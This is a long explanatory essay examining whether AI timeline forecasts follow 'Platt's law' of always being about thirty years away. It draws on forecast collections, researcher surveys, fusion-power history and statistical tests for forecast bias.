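He warned that the data were very sparse, but he still saw a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. The preference was much stronger among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers, so any shared habit belonged mostly to people with a special interest in general AI.

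### Forecasts that haven't had time to fail

Armstrong and Sotala also picked out the 15 forecasts that had already failed, most of them from before the 1980s. The horizons of these forecasts had much the same spread as those in the whole collection. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as their predecessors.

AI Impacts objects that this comparison ignores *censoring*, which here means that the record of failures leaves out forecasts whose dates haven't arrived yet. A ten-year forecast made in 2000 could fail by 2010, but a thirty-year forecast made that year couldn't fail until 2030. A list of failures therefore contains too many short forecasts, whatever the forecasters' habits were.

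In AI Impacts' example, people spend thirty years dividing their forecasts between ten, twenty and thirty years. Suppose one person gives each answer in 1980, 1990 and 2000, and AI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2010:

| Forecast made in | "Ten years" | "Twenty years" | "Thirty years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990: failed | 2000: failed | 2010: failed |
| 1990 | 2000: failed | 2010: failed | 2020: still open |
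| 2000 | 2010: failed | 2020: still open | 2030: still open |

Six of the nine forecasts have failed. Ten-year forecasts make up a third of the whole set but half of the failures. The average horizon is 20 years for the whole set and just under 17 for the failures. People's forecasting habits have not changed, though an analyst who compared the two groups might conclude that short forecasts were especially bad or that people had become more patient.

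Now suppose the failures look just like the whole collection, as Armstrong and Sotala found. The failed ten-, twenty- and thirty-year forecasts are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so the whole collection must be too, which means that forecasters' habits must have changed. This could happen if nine more people made forecasts in 2010, with six saying ten years and three saying twenty, bringing the totals to 9, 6 and 3. An exact match would therefore be a sign that new forecasters differed from old ones, whereas Armstrong and Sotala took the match as a sign that forecasters were repeating themselves.

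The problem would be small if the gaps between forecasts were much longer than their horizons. If each group in the example had made its forecasts a century after the previous group, all the old forecasts would have failed before the new ones were made. In the real data, both the horizons and the gaps are around twenty years.

Armstrong's earlier post addresses part of this. He noticed that very long forecasts were missing from the failures, and explained that nobody before the 1990s had given a horizon of more than fifty years. Early sceptics tended to say that AI was impossible, so they gave no date to plot. This explains why forecasts of a century or more are missing, but not why a thirty-year forecast made in 1995 would be, since it would still have been open when Armstrong and Sotala were writing. With only 15 failures, a graph can show little more than a rough resemblance.

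A fairer comparison sorts forecasts by when people made them, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 this way and found the two groups very similar. For any given horizon, the shares of forecasters in each group who expected AI within that time differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance. So Armstrong and Sotala may have been right that forecasters kept giving similar horizons, even though their comparison with failed forecasts couldn't show it. AI Impacts counts the similarity as some evidence against the newer forecasts, if the methods behind the old ones were bad.

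### The early optimists

AI Impacts had only six forecasts from before 1980, and all six were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been like the rest, each forecast would have had about an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been about 1 in 64.

Some of the best-known quotations from that period are also less reliable than they look. Muehlhauser examined a 1970 *Life* magazine article in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused Darrach of inventing quotations. Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs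 that involve dealing flexibly with rough surroundings or face-to-face contact, so he may not have meant human-level AI in the modern sense.

A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought, and about ten times as many people answered it as made the six published forecasts. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty, meaning after 2022. The median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts compared this with ten surveys since 2005, and only two had a longer median. The form doesn't seem to have offered a choice between twenty and fifty years, so the true median may have been somewhat lower. Even so, these researchers weren't noticeably more optimistic than their successors.

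Under Armstrong's rule for combining opinions, a survey like this counts as one forecast, the same as a remark by a single journalist. A commenter on his post suggested separating people who choose to publish a date from people who give one when asked, since anyone who thinks AI is close has more reason to bring it up. The 1972 survey is consistent with that suggestion. The early bias towards dates that were too soon may largely reflect who chose to speak up.

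### Who is in the collection

Muehlhauser found a related problem when he sorted 65 individual forecasts from the MIRI collection by author. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for about 70% of the forecasts. The futurists talked to one another regularly, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

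The collection also reflects who searched for the forecasts. MIRI's contractors assembled it, and Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was one of the futurists on those mailing lists. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thought that searchers from another community, such as machine learning, might have found a rather different set of forecasts, and he advised against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in this one.

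The record also has a large gap between 1971 and 1992, when the searchers found only three individual forecasts, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extended trends in computing power until they matched the brain. Muehlhauser thinks most experts stopped discussing human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, because the early optimism had failed so publicly. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. The record contains a few optimists up to about 1970, then very few forecasts, and then a wave of them from people who mostly knew each other, so it is misleading to describe the whole field as predicting the same date decade after decade.

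### A line through the forecasts

After Yudkowsky's essay appeared, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett tested Platt's law more directly. If the law held exactly, plotting the year each forecaster predicted for human-level AI against the year of the forecast would give a straight line. Barnett fitted a regression line to AI Impacts' data to see how closely the forecasts matched the law. *Biological Anchors* reproduces his results.

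With every forecast included, the fit was poor. The regression line implied that a forecast made when Cotra was writing should put human-level AI more than thirty years away. This agreed with Karnofsky's complaint that people who see Platt's law in the graph are mentally excluding the outliers. Barnett replied that ordinary regression is very sensitive to outliers. It minimises the squared distances from the line, so a forecast 100 years from the line counts a hundred times as much as one 10 years from it. When he removed all forecasts beyond 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary, the law looked passable. The median remaining forecast was 25 years ahead.

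However, the cut-off keeps a forecast made in 1990 that human-level AI is 100 years away, but excludes the same forecast made in 2010. The longest forecasts all come from the 1990s or later, so removing them makes recent forecasters look more like the early ones than they were. A method that gives outliers less weight without discarding them would be a better test.

Alexander considered two weaker versions of the law. The first is that the average forecast date moves forward by about a year each year, which he thought was roughly true from 1960 to the present but not obviously true after 1980. The second is that forecasts average thirty years out, which is more or less right for the trimmed data. But any set of forecasts has some average, and he wasn't sure that Cotra's forecast, which he put at 32 years out, was close enough to 25 to count against her.

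### Surveys since 2016

Repeated surveys avoid many of these problems, because the organisers choose whom to ask and can use the same wording each time. Since 2016, Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have been asking researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when there will be a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*. They define this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press, gives the median answer from each of the four rounds. The last column shows what Platt's law would have predicted:

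| Survey year | Median date | Years away | Thirty years away would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2046 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2052 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2053 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2054 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives 2060 for the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2024, these researchers' date moved 19 years earlier. If they had been following Platt's law, it would have moved eight years later. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys, so the respondents were probably reacting to what AI could do. The median presumably passed through 30 years as it fell from 37 to 24. A survey at that moment would have matched Platt's law perfectly, even though the respondents were abandoning their old answer.

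However, the researchers don't seem to have had firm views. The 2016 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which Grace regarded as the same question in different words. The median answer was 2138, 122 years away. By 2024 it had fallen to 2098, still 74 years away. Under both wordings, the forecast wait became shorter, but the choice of wording affected the answers more than eight years of progress in AI did.

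The sample is another source of doubt. For the 2024 round, the organisers wrote to almost 20,000 addresses and got 1,580 usable respondents. They thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey drew its names. The answers date from December 2024, but the organisers didn't publish them until September 2026.

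Answers about particular tasks give more support to the idea of a fixed horizon. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) compares the 2016 and 2022 answers to the same questions about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The predicted dates would have moved by six years if respondents had been naming fixed horizons, and not at all if they had been naming fixed dates. The median shift was three years, halfway between these predictions.

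Some of the individual answers are embarrassing. An AI system called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and the judges Alexander relied on agreed that this met the poker milestone. In 2022 the median respondent expected it in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had put those between four and ten years away. For hard-sounding but feasible tasks, they seem to have had a stock answer of about five years, and they kept giving it when the task was already done or nearly done. (The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has also found experts underestimating AI benchmark scores, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.)

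Metaculus, where anyone can enter forecasts and build a track record, shows much larger swings. Alexander followed the easier of its two main questions on general AI, which asks for a system that can pass a school exam, play video games and do well in a Turing test. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then gradually rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, and fell again in April 2022, when Google published results from a larger language model called PaLM. By 2023 forecasters expected general AI in roughly a decade or less. A group that always predicted AI in thirty years wouldn't produce these swings, but the swings also make the forecasts harder to trust.

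The date also depended heavily on which Metaculus question was used. In a March 2022 tweet that appears in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Barnett pointed out that the median on his own question about transformative AI was later than 2100. Depending on the question they chose, someone could have found a forecast that matched thirty years or one that clearly didn't.

Astral Codex Ten found in early 2026 that forecast horizons had mostly stayed short among people who follow AI closely. In an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% of AI researchers thought general AI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five, so the median answer was less than five years away. But only 103 people took part, which makes this weak evidence about researchers in general, and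 people still disagree widely about what would count as general AI, since 22% thought it already existed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts that experts and other groups made in 2026, though on a narrower question than human-level AI. The median expert thought there was an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, said 2028, and the public said 2037. The experts therefore expected to wait four years, the superforecasters two and the public eleven. When the survey opened in April, AI could reach that success rate only on tasks of about an hour and a half. All three groups expected this to rise to three to four hours by the end of the year, so they disagreed mainly about progress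 after that.

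## How a sound forecaster can keep giving the same number of years

Suppose an AI forecaster had followed Platt's law perfectly, saying "thirty years" in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2020. For some events, that would have been the right estimate every time, and for others a good forecaster should name a longer wait each time. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable starting beliefs about when AI will arrive imply the same remaining wait after time has passed, so forecasts that never change are weaker evidence of error than they seem.

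### When the yearly chance is known

An atom of caesium-137 has a half-life of about thirty years, which means it has an even chance of decaying within that time. If it hasn't decayed after ten years, it still has an even chance of decaying within the next thirty, because its chance of decaying doesn't change with age. A physicist who says "thirty years" both times has moved the date ten years later without making a mistake. The forecast is also sound because it depends on the facts, and the physicist would say "two years" for an atom of caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years.

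If an event has the same chance p of happening every year, the probability of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals one half after 30 years when p is about 2.3%. The calculation doesn't depend on how many years have already passed, so the median wait stays at 30 years for as long as the event hasn't happened.

A forecaster whose dates only ever get later isn't necessarily biased, because the dates get later only for events that haven't happened yet. Imagine 1,000 separate events, each with a median wait of thirty years. The forecaster expects 500 of them by year 30. In the first ten years, about 206 happen. Each of the other 794 now has a 37% chance of happening by year 30, so about 294 more should happen by then. The expected total is still 500, so the forecaster has postponed 794 dates without changing the forecast for the whole group.

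The changes to the average date also roughly cancel out. The average wait for these events is about 43 years, longer than the median because a few take a very long time. After ten years, the forecaster moves the average date of the 794 remaining events ten years later, which adds 7,940 years in total. The 206 events that happened in those ten years took less than five years on average, about 38.5 years less than the forecaster's average, which subtracts about the same total.

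This forecaster can still appear biased in a record that scores medians. A median of 30 years is too early for half the events and too late for the other half, but it misses by much more when it is too early, so the average error is about −13 years. To get an average error of zero, the forecaster would have to give the average wait of 43 years.

A record for a single event can look much worse. An event with a median wait of thirty years has a 25% chance of not having happened after sixty. By then, forecasts of "thirty years" made in years 0, 10, 20 and 30 have all failed. One sound forecaster in four would have this record. A single long wait caused all four failures, so they are not independent.

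### When the yearly chance is unknown

A forecaster has to estimate the yearly chance of inventing human-level AI, and each year that passes without it is some evidence that the chance is low. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The average yearly chance at the start is 5.5%. After ten years, 35% of easy problems remain unsolved and 90% of hard ones do, so a problem that is still unsolved is probably hard. Its average yearly chance has fallen to about 3.5%, and the forecaster should expect a longer wait than at the start.

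Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a yearly rate with a *gamma distribution*, which has a shape, a, and a rate, b. The forecaster's best guess at the yearly rate is a/b, and for the same best guess, a larger a means more confidence in it. The median remaining wait follows in four steps:

1. If the yearly rate were known to be λ, the probability of no event in t years would be e^(−λt).
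2. Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives (b/(b + t))^a.
3. After t years without the event, the forecaster's beliefs still follow a gamma distribution with the same a, but with b + t in place of b. The probability of s more years without the event is therefore ((b + t)/(b + t + s))^a.
4. Setting this to one half and solving for s gives a median remaining wait of (b + t)(2^(1/a) − 1).

With a = 1 and b = 30, the formula reduces to 30 + t. The forecaster starts by predicting thirty years and, if nothing has happened after ten, predicts forty more. Someone who began in 1990 would first name 2020 and in 2000 would name 2040, moving the date twenty years later in a decade.

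How quickly the wait grows depends on how sure the forecaster was at the start:

| Shape a | Rate b | Wait at the start | Wait after 10 years | Wait after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 years | 60 years | 120 years |
| 1 | 30 | 30 years | 40 years | 60 years |
| 4 | 159 | 30 years | 32 years | 36 years |
| Very large | Very large | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |

The last row is the caesium atom, where the forecaster is certain of the rate and so learns nothing from waiting. The forecaster in the first row has very little idea whether the problem is easy or nearly impossible, so ten years without a solution are enough to double the forecast wait.

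The early events still balance the postponements. With a = 1 and b = 30, the event has a 25% chance of happening in the first ten years and, if it doesn't, a one-in-three chance of happening in the next twenty. Together these give a 50% chance by year 30, as the forecaster said at the start.

### Laplace's rule and AI dates

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses this kind of reasoning to forecast AGI. It starts with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer, the *rule of succession*, is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days with a sunrise.

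Researchers founded AI as a field in 1956, so by 2020 they had gone 64 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule then gives a 1-in-66 chance of AGI in the next year, and about 20% by 2036. Under this rule, the median remaining wait is always one year longer than the time already spent, so someone using it would have forecast 30 more years in 1985 and 65 more in 2020.

Davidson thinks these probabilities are too high. Before any research has taken place, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is absurd for an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depends on how you divide up the time. It drops to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. (Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, propose their own correction for using the rule over time.)

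Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a lower chance, 1/N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is 1/(N + n), and the median remaining wait is N − 1 + n years. With N = 31, the wait is thirty years at the start and forty after ten failed years, as in the gamma example with a = 1 and b = 30.

Davidson's own central value was 1 in 300, based on rough comparisons with other ambitious research and with past technologies that transformed society. That gives a median wait of 299 years in 1956 and 363 years in 2020, with a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He then measured effort by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. Both were rising quickly, so the coming years would contain more attempts, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8% or 15%. His overall estimate was 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

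These numbers make the model a poor defence of Platt's law. A median of thirty years in 1956 would need a first-year chance of 1 in 31, and Davidson thought anything above 1 in 50 was hard to justify. By 2020 the same forecaster should have given a median of 94 years. In the simplest version of the model, the median remaining wait is always at least as long as the 64 years already spent, so no first-year chance gives thirty years in 2020, and anyone who forecast that needed some other reason.

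A sound forecaster could keep giving the same number of years if progress depends on the amount of research done rather than on the number of years that pass. A forecaster who began with little idea of the difficulty would then put the median at the point when the total research ever done has doubled. If that total doubles every thirty years, the forecaster should say "thirty years" whenever anyone asks.

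### Which technologies people remember

Suppose people are working on 1,000 technologies, each with a known, constant chance of being achieved each year and a median wait of thirty years. After sixty years, about 250 have still not been achieved, each with a string of failed forecasts. Any technology described as "always thirty years away" must come from those 250, because nobody says this about a technology that already exists. The forecasters used the same sound method for the other 750, but their record on those is forgotten or looks much better.

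The effect is stronger when technologies differ in their chances of arriving, because the easy ones arrive first. The ones left on the list are then harder than average, and early forecasts for them will have been too optimistic, even if the same forecasters were right on average about the full set. This differs from censoring because whole technologies are missing from the list because they succeeded.

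A list of successes has the opposite fault. Davidson lists 11 major achievements in science and technology that took a median of 75 years to complete, and admits that choosing successful fields biases the list. It would be fairer to follow problems chosen without regard to how they turned out. He also cites research on notable mathematical conjectures that weren't explicitly selected for difficulty. An unsolved conjecture had about a 1-in-170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. If that chance is constant, the median wait is about 118 years, whether the conjecture is new or already a century old. Davidson doubts that building AGI is much like proving a theorem, so he gives this comparison little weight.

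### Fusion power and money that never came

Apart from AI, the best-known technology said to be "always thirty years away" is fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In the United States, some of the forecast dates depended on funding. In 1976, ERDA, the government agency then in charge of energy research, published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. It set out five plans for building a demonstration reactor, one for each level of funding, and gave dates for four of them. ERDA explained that it needed several plans because other people would decide its funding.

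| ERDA's plan | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I: Research at an arbitrary level | "might never be built" | not given |
| II: Moderate growth | early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III: Aggressive | late 1990s | $15.5 billion |
| IV: Accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V: Maximum effort | around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Under the third plan, ERDA's reference case, a reactor would be running in 1998. No such reactor opened, so the date is easy to quote as a failed forecast.

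Congress didn't provide the planned money either. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) lists the programme's funding for each year. Converted to 1978 dollars, the total for 1978 to 1998 is about $4.5 billion, or 29% of what the reference case required. In 1995, when spending under that plan would have peaked, the programme received about 16% of the planned amount. Even the second plan needed $10.9 billion over the same period. Actual spending therefore best fits the first of ERDA's five plans, which had no date.

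A forecast of this kind is *conditional*, meaning that it says what will happen if something else happens first. If the condition fails, the forecast hasn't been refuted. This defence works only if the forecaster stated the condition in advance. ERDA did so by publishing different dates for different budgets, so the condition wasn't an excuse invented in 1998. But the forecast hasn't been confirmed either, because nobody can tell from the record whether $15.5 billion would have produced a reactor on time.

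Two later targets failed in the same way. In 1980, a law set a target of a demonstration reactor by 2000, but Congress never provided the money. In 1990, an advisory committee recommended aiming for 2025, assuming the yearly budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. The actual 1996 budget was $244 million. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, attributes both failures mainly to a lack of money. Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he had an interest in blaming the budget, but Rowberg's figures support him on how little money there was.

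A sound forecast can stay at the same number of years because the work isn't funded. A project that needs 22 years of funded work is 22 years away today and will still be 22 years away in a decade if nobody starts. Official fusion forecasts were less steady. In 1974, officials expected a demonstration reactor in the late 1990s, about 25 years away. By 1984, the Department of Energy expected practical fusion power to take 40 to 50 years, and in 2000 Rowberg reported estimates that a commercial plant could take as long as 50 years at existing budgets. These forecasts weren't all for the same event, but the wait generally got longer rather than staying at 30 years.

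### What the funded work showed

Congress did pay for one important part of the plan, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton. (A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds extremely hot fuel in place with magnetic fields.) ERDA expected it to start operating in mid-1981. According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Department of Energy hoped the reactor would reach *breakeven* in 1986, where fusion releases as much energy as the machine uses to heat the fuel.

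Rowberg writes that the department scheduled this demonstration several times but kept postponing the experiments. By 2000, the best result from any of the large tokamaks was about 60% of breakeven, while a working power plant would need to produce more than ten times the heating energy. So the physics was difficult even where there was money to work on it. An essay in the journal Inference concludes that fusion's delay has no simple explanation, and cites the many scientific and engineering problems and doubts about whether anyone needed fusion.

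This makes 1998 look optimistic even for a fully funded programme. It doesn't show how late the reactor would have been, because ERDA had allowed for some disappointment, and the pessimistic version of its aggressive plan put the tokamak reactor in 2005.

There is also a question of how useful the forecast was to someone who just wanted to know when fusion power would arrive. That person needed a forecast of the funding as well. Suppose a listener in 1976 gave a 20% chance to full funding, a 60% chance to a reactor by 1998 if the money came, and a 2% chance if it didn't. The overall probability would be

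0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 14%.

The same person can therefore think a project would probably succeed by 1998 if funded and still bet heavily against it succeeding by then. Anyone who saw that the funding condition was not met in 1980, and again after 1990, should have thought it unlikely to be met the next time, however good the engineering forecast was.

### How far a date may move

In ten years, the constant-chance and unknown-chance forecasters had learned only that the event hadn't happened. For his model, Davidson similarly imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He says the model's weaknesses include leaving out evidence about how close AGI is, which he notes some people consider the most important evidence. A forecaster who reads about new AI systems knows more than that isolated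 person. If they keep forecasting a thirty-year wait for decades, either the good and bad news has happened to balance out each time or they aren't responding to it.

If a forecaster learns only that an event hasn't happened yet, how far they can postpone their median date depends on how likely they had thought it was to happen by now. If that probability was q, ruling out the dates that have passed leaves 1 − q. The new median splits this in half, so it falls at the date by which they had originally given the event a probability of q + (1 − q)/2, or (1 + q)/2. With a constant chance each year and an original median wait of thirty years, q is 21% after ten years. The new median is then the date by which the forecaster had originally given the event a probability of about 60%, which is year 40, again thirty years away.

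The passage of time alone would have moved Cotra's forecast less. In Alexander's account, her median was 2052 and she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031. If it hasn't arrived by then and nobody has learned anything else, her median should move to the year that originally had a 55% probability. Her probabilities were rising quickly around 2050, so the median would move only a few years later. She would need some further reason to move it 11 years later, which would keep the wait the same.

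The same applies to engineering projects that must go through several stages. Nobody in 1976 thought a demonstration fusion reactor might exist in 1978, so its absence that year was no reason to forecast a later date.

A receding date is hardest to justify when it comes from extrapolating a measured trend, because the predicted year should stay the same if the trend continues as expected. Moravec's date of 2010, for example, came from a trend in computer hardware. If that trend had continued as he expected and he had repeated the calculation in 1998, he should have got 2010 again, 12 years away instead of 22.

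A new measurement can justify a later date, for example if computers stop getting cheaper as quickly, but the change in the forecast's assumptions has to be large enough to account for the delay. If the amount of affordable training grows by a factor of two and a half each year, as Cotra assumed, her estimate of the training required would have had to rise almost ten thousandfold over a decade to keep AI thirty years away throughout. A forecaster who raises an estimate that much should be able to say what they learned about AI that led them to do so.

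## Testing a record of forecasts for bias

Whether a forecaster responds to the facts is easier to judge from many forecasts than from one. Economists have had the most practice at this, because new figures for inflation and output come out every few months and show how far off each forecast was.

### The average error

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast how many months six building projects will take:

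| Project | Actual | Ana | Error | Ben | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 14 | −7 | 25 | +4 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | −4 | 24 | +2 |
| 3 | 30 | 22 | −8 | 24 | −6 |
| 4 | 31 | 26 | −5 | 22 | −9 |
| 5 | 35 | 30 | −5 | 24 | −11 |
| 6 | 41 | 34 | −7 | 25 | −16 |
| Average | 30 | 24 | −6 | 24 | −6 |

Ana's and Ben's forecasts are both six months too early on average. The *standard error* helps show whether that could be chance. It is the standard deviation of the errors divided by the square root of the number of forecasts, and it is roughly how far an average of six errors would stray by luck. The standard error is 0.63 months for Ana and 3.15 months for Ben.

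With six forecasts, the usual convention is to call a forecaster biased if the average error is more than about 2.6 standard errors from zero. An unbiased forecaster would fail this test about 5% of the time. Ana's average error is 9.5 standard errors from zero, so she fails. Ben's is 1.9, so he passes, but only because his errors are so scattered. Ana's forecasts are more useful than Ben's once a reader corrects for her bias.

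### Regressing the outcome on the forecast

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed a test that separates the two cases. It fits a straight line through the record:

outcome = a + b × forecast.

If the forecasts are unbiased at every level, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. The test checks whether the fitted intercept and slope differ from those values by more than chance would explain.

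Ana's line has an intercept of 6 and a slope of 1. When she forecasts ten more months for one project than another, it takes about ten months longer, so her bias is a constant offset. Ben's line has an intercept of 30 and a slope of 0, which indicates a fixed answer. Whatever he forecasts, the best guess is 30 months, the average for all the projects.

Mincer and Zarnowitz tested business forecasts of the US economy from 1953 to 1963. One group's forecasts of consumer spending were $8.8 billion too low on average, when the true average was $296.4 billion, and this bias accounted for 76% of their mean squared error. When the same group's forecast of spending on plant and equipment was $10 billion higher, actual spending tended to be only about $6 billion higher, a slope of about 0.6.

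The regression works poorly for the forecasters it should expose. Ben's forecasts range only from 22 to 25 months, which is too narrow to estimate the slope precisely. His slope of 0 has a standard error of 3.5, so the test can't rule out a slope of 1, and if he had forecast 24 months every time, there would be no slope to calculate. It helps to regress the forecasts on the outcomes instead, which estimates how much the forecast changes when the outcome changes by a month. This slope is 0.96 for Ana, with a standard error of 0.10, and 0 for Ben, with a standard error of 0.07. A slope near 0 means that the forecasts don't follow the outcomes, but a slope somewhat below 1 is no fault, because even a sound forecaster can't foresee everything that makes one project longer than another.

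### Predictable revisions

Both of these tests need outcomes. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, instead tested how forecasters revise their forecasts of the same event, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. If Ana knows today that she will add two months to her forecast in the spring, she should add them now. Her earlier revisions should therefore not predict her later ones.

Suppose Ana revises each forecast after six months and again after twelve:

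| Project | First forecast | Revision at 6 months | Revision at 12 months | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +3 | +2 | 21 |
| 2 | 18 | +1 | +1 | 22 |
| 3 | 22 | +3 | +3 | 30 |
| 4 | 26 | +2 | +1 | 31 |
| 5 | 30 | +1 | +2 | 35 |
| 6 | 34 | +2 | +3 | 41 |

The simplest check is to count directions, as Arai (2014) does in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections*. If each revision were equally likely to go up or down, the two revisions for a project would match half the time, and all six pairs would match only once in 64 records. A regression uses the sizes as well. For Ana it gives

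later revision = 1 + 0.5 × earlier revision,

where both numbers should be zero. Someone who saw her add two months at the first revision should have expected another two at the next. With only two revisions per project, the test works only because it combines all six projects, an approach that Clements (1997) explored in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*.

Forecasters often revise slowly. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and in 50 of them revisions tended to go in the same direction as the ones before. Arai found the same pattern in the unemployment projections of the Federal Reserve's policymakers. Their revisions for 2010 and 2011 had correlations of about 0.5 with their previous revisions, compared with near zero for a survey of professional forecasters. Arai used revisions because the Fed had been publishing these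 projections for only seven years, too few for a useful test of errors. But those years included the financial crisis, and a run of bad news can produce a run of revisions in one direction even if nobody is slow to react.

A forecaster who ignores the evidence can easily pass this test. If Ben says 24 months and never changes his forecast, there are no revisions to predict.

### Does the Bank of Korea lean toward its target?

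A central bank that aims for 2% inflation may be tempted to forecast 2%. For *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) hand-collected the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts for half-year periods from 1999 to 2024. The bank's target was about 3% for most of the years to 2015 and has been 2% since.

They began with the average error and the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression. Then they split the forecasts according to whether inflation was below or above the target when the bank made them. The p-values below give the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no bias, so a small value counts against the bank. Errors are in percentage points, with the sign changed to forecast minus outcome:

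| Quarters ahead | Forecasts | Average error | p: average error | Slope | p: regression | p: too high when below target | p: too low when above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | +0.08 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 36 | +0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | <0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 42 | +0.23 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 25 | +0.30 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
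| 4 | 26 | −0.13 | 0.76 | 0.42 | <0.01 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

In the standard tests, no average error is significant at the 5% level, and the forecasts fail the regression test only at four quarters. Splitting the forecasts by whether inflation was below or above target shows that, at one and three quarters, the bank tended to forecast too much inflation when it was below target and too little when it was above. These errors had cancelled out in the overall average. Seong and Lee also ran the regression with separate lines for the two groups and found bias in at least one group at every horizon except zero.

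The one-quarter result is less secure than it looks. For a February forecast of inflation from January to June, Seong and Lee assign the group by inflation from January to March. Those months make up half of the forecast period and aren't over when the forecast comes out. An unexpectedly low first quarter can therefore put a forecast in the "below target" group and also make it too high, even if the forecaster is sound. The three-quarter result is less exposed to this problem because the quarter that determines the group comes before the forecast period. But it rests on 15 forecasts in the below-target group and 10 in the above-target group, and the errors come in long runs, with forecasts too high from 2013 to 2016 and too low in 2021 and 2022. Seong and Lee use standard errors that allow for such runs, but these work poorly in samples this small.

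The bias is still plausible, and Seong and Lee cite a study of the European Central Bank that found the same pattern. The pattern could come from reluctance to admit that the target will be missed, or from an honest belief that policy would bring inflation back faster than it did. Either would produce the same record of errors.

### Events that can prove a forecaster right early

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studies a bias that applies more directly to date forecasts. A prediction of war before 2030 could be proved right next month but can't be proved wrong until 2030. A forecaster who prefers earlier credit therefore has a reason to overstate the chance of war.

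Suppose an event has a true probability p, including a probability q of happening early, and the forecaster values early rewards more by a fraction r. Under the Brier score, the forecast that serves the forecaster best is

(p + qr) / (1 + qr).

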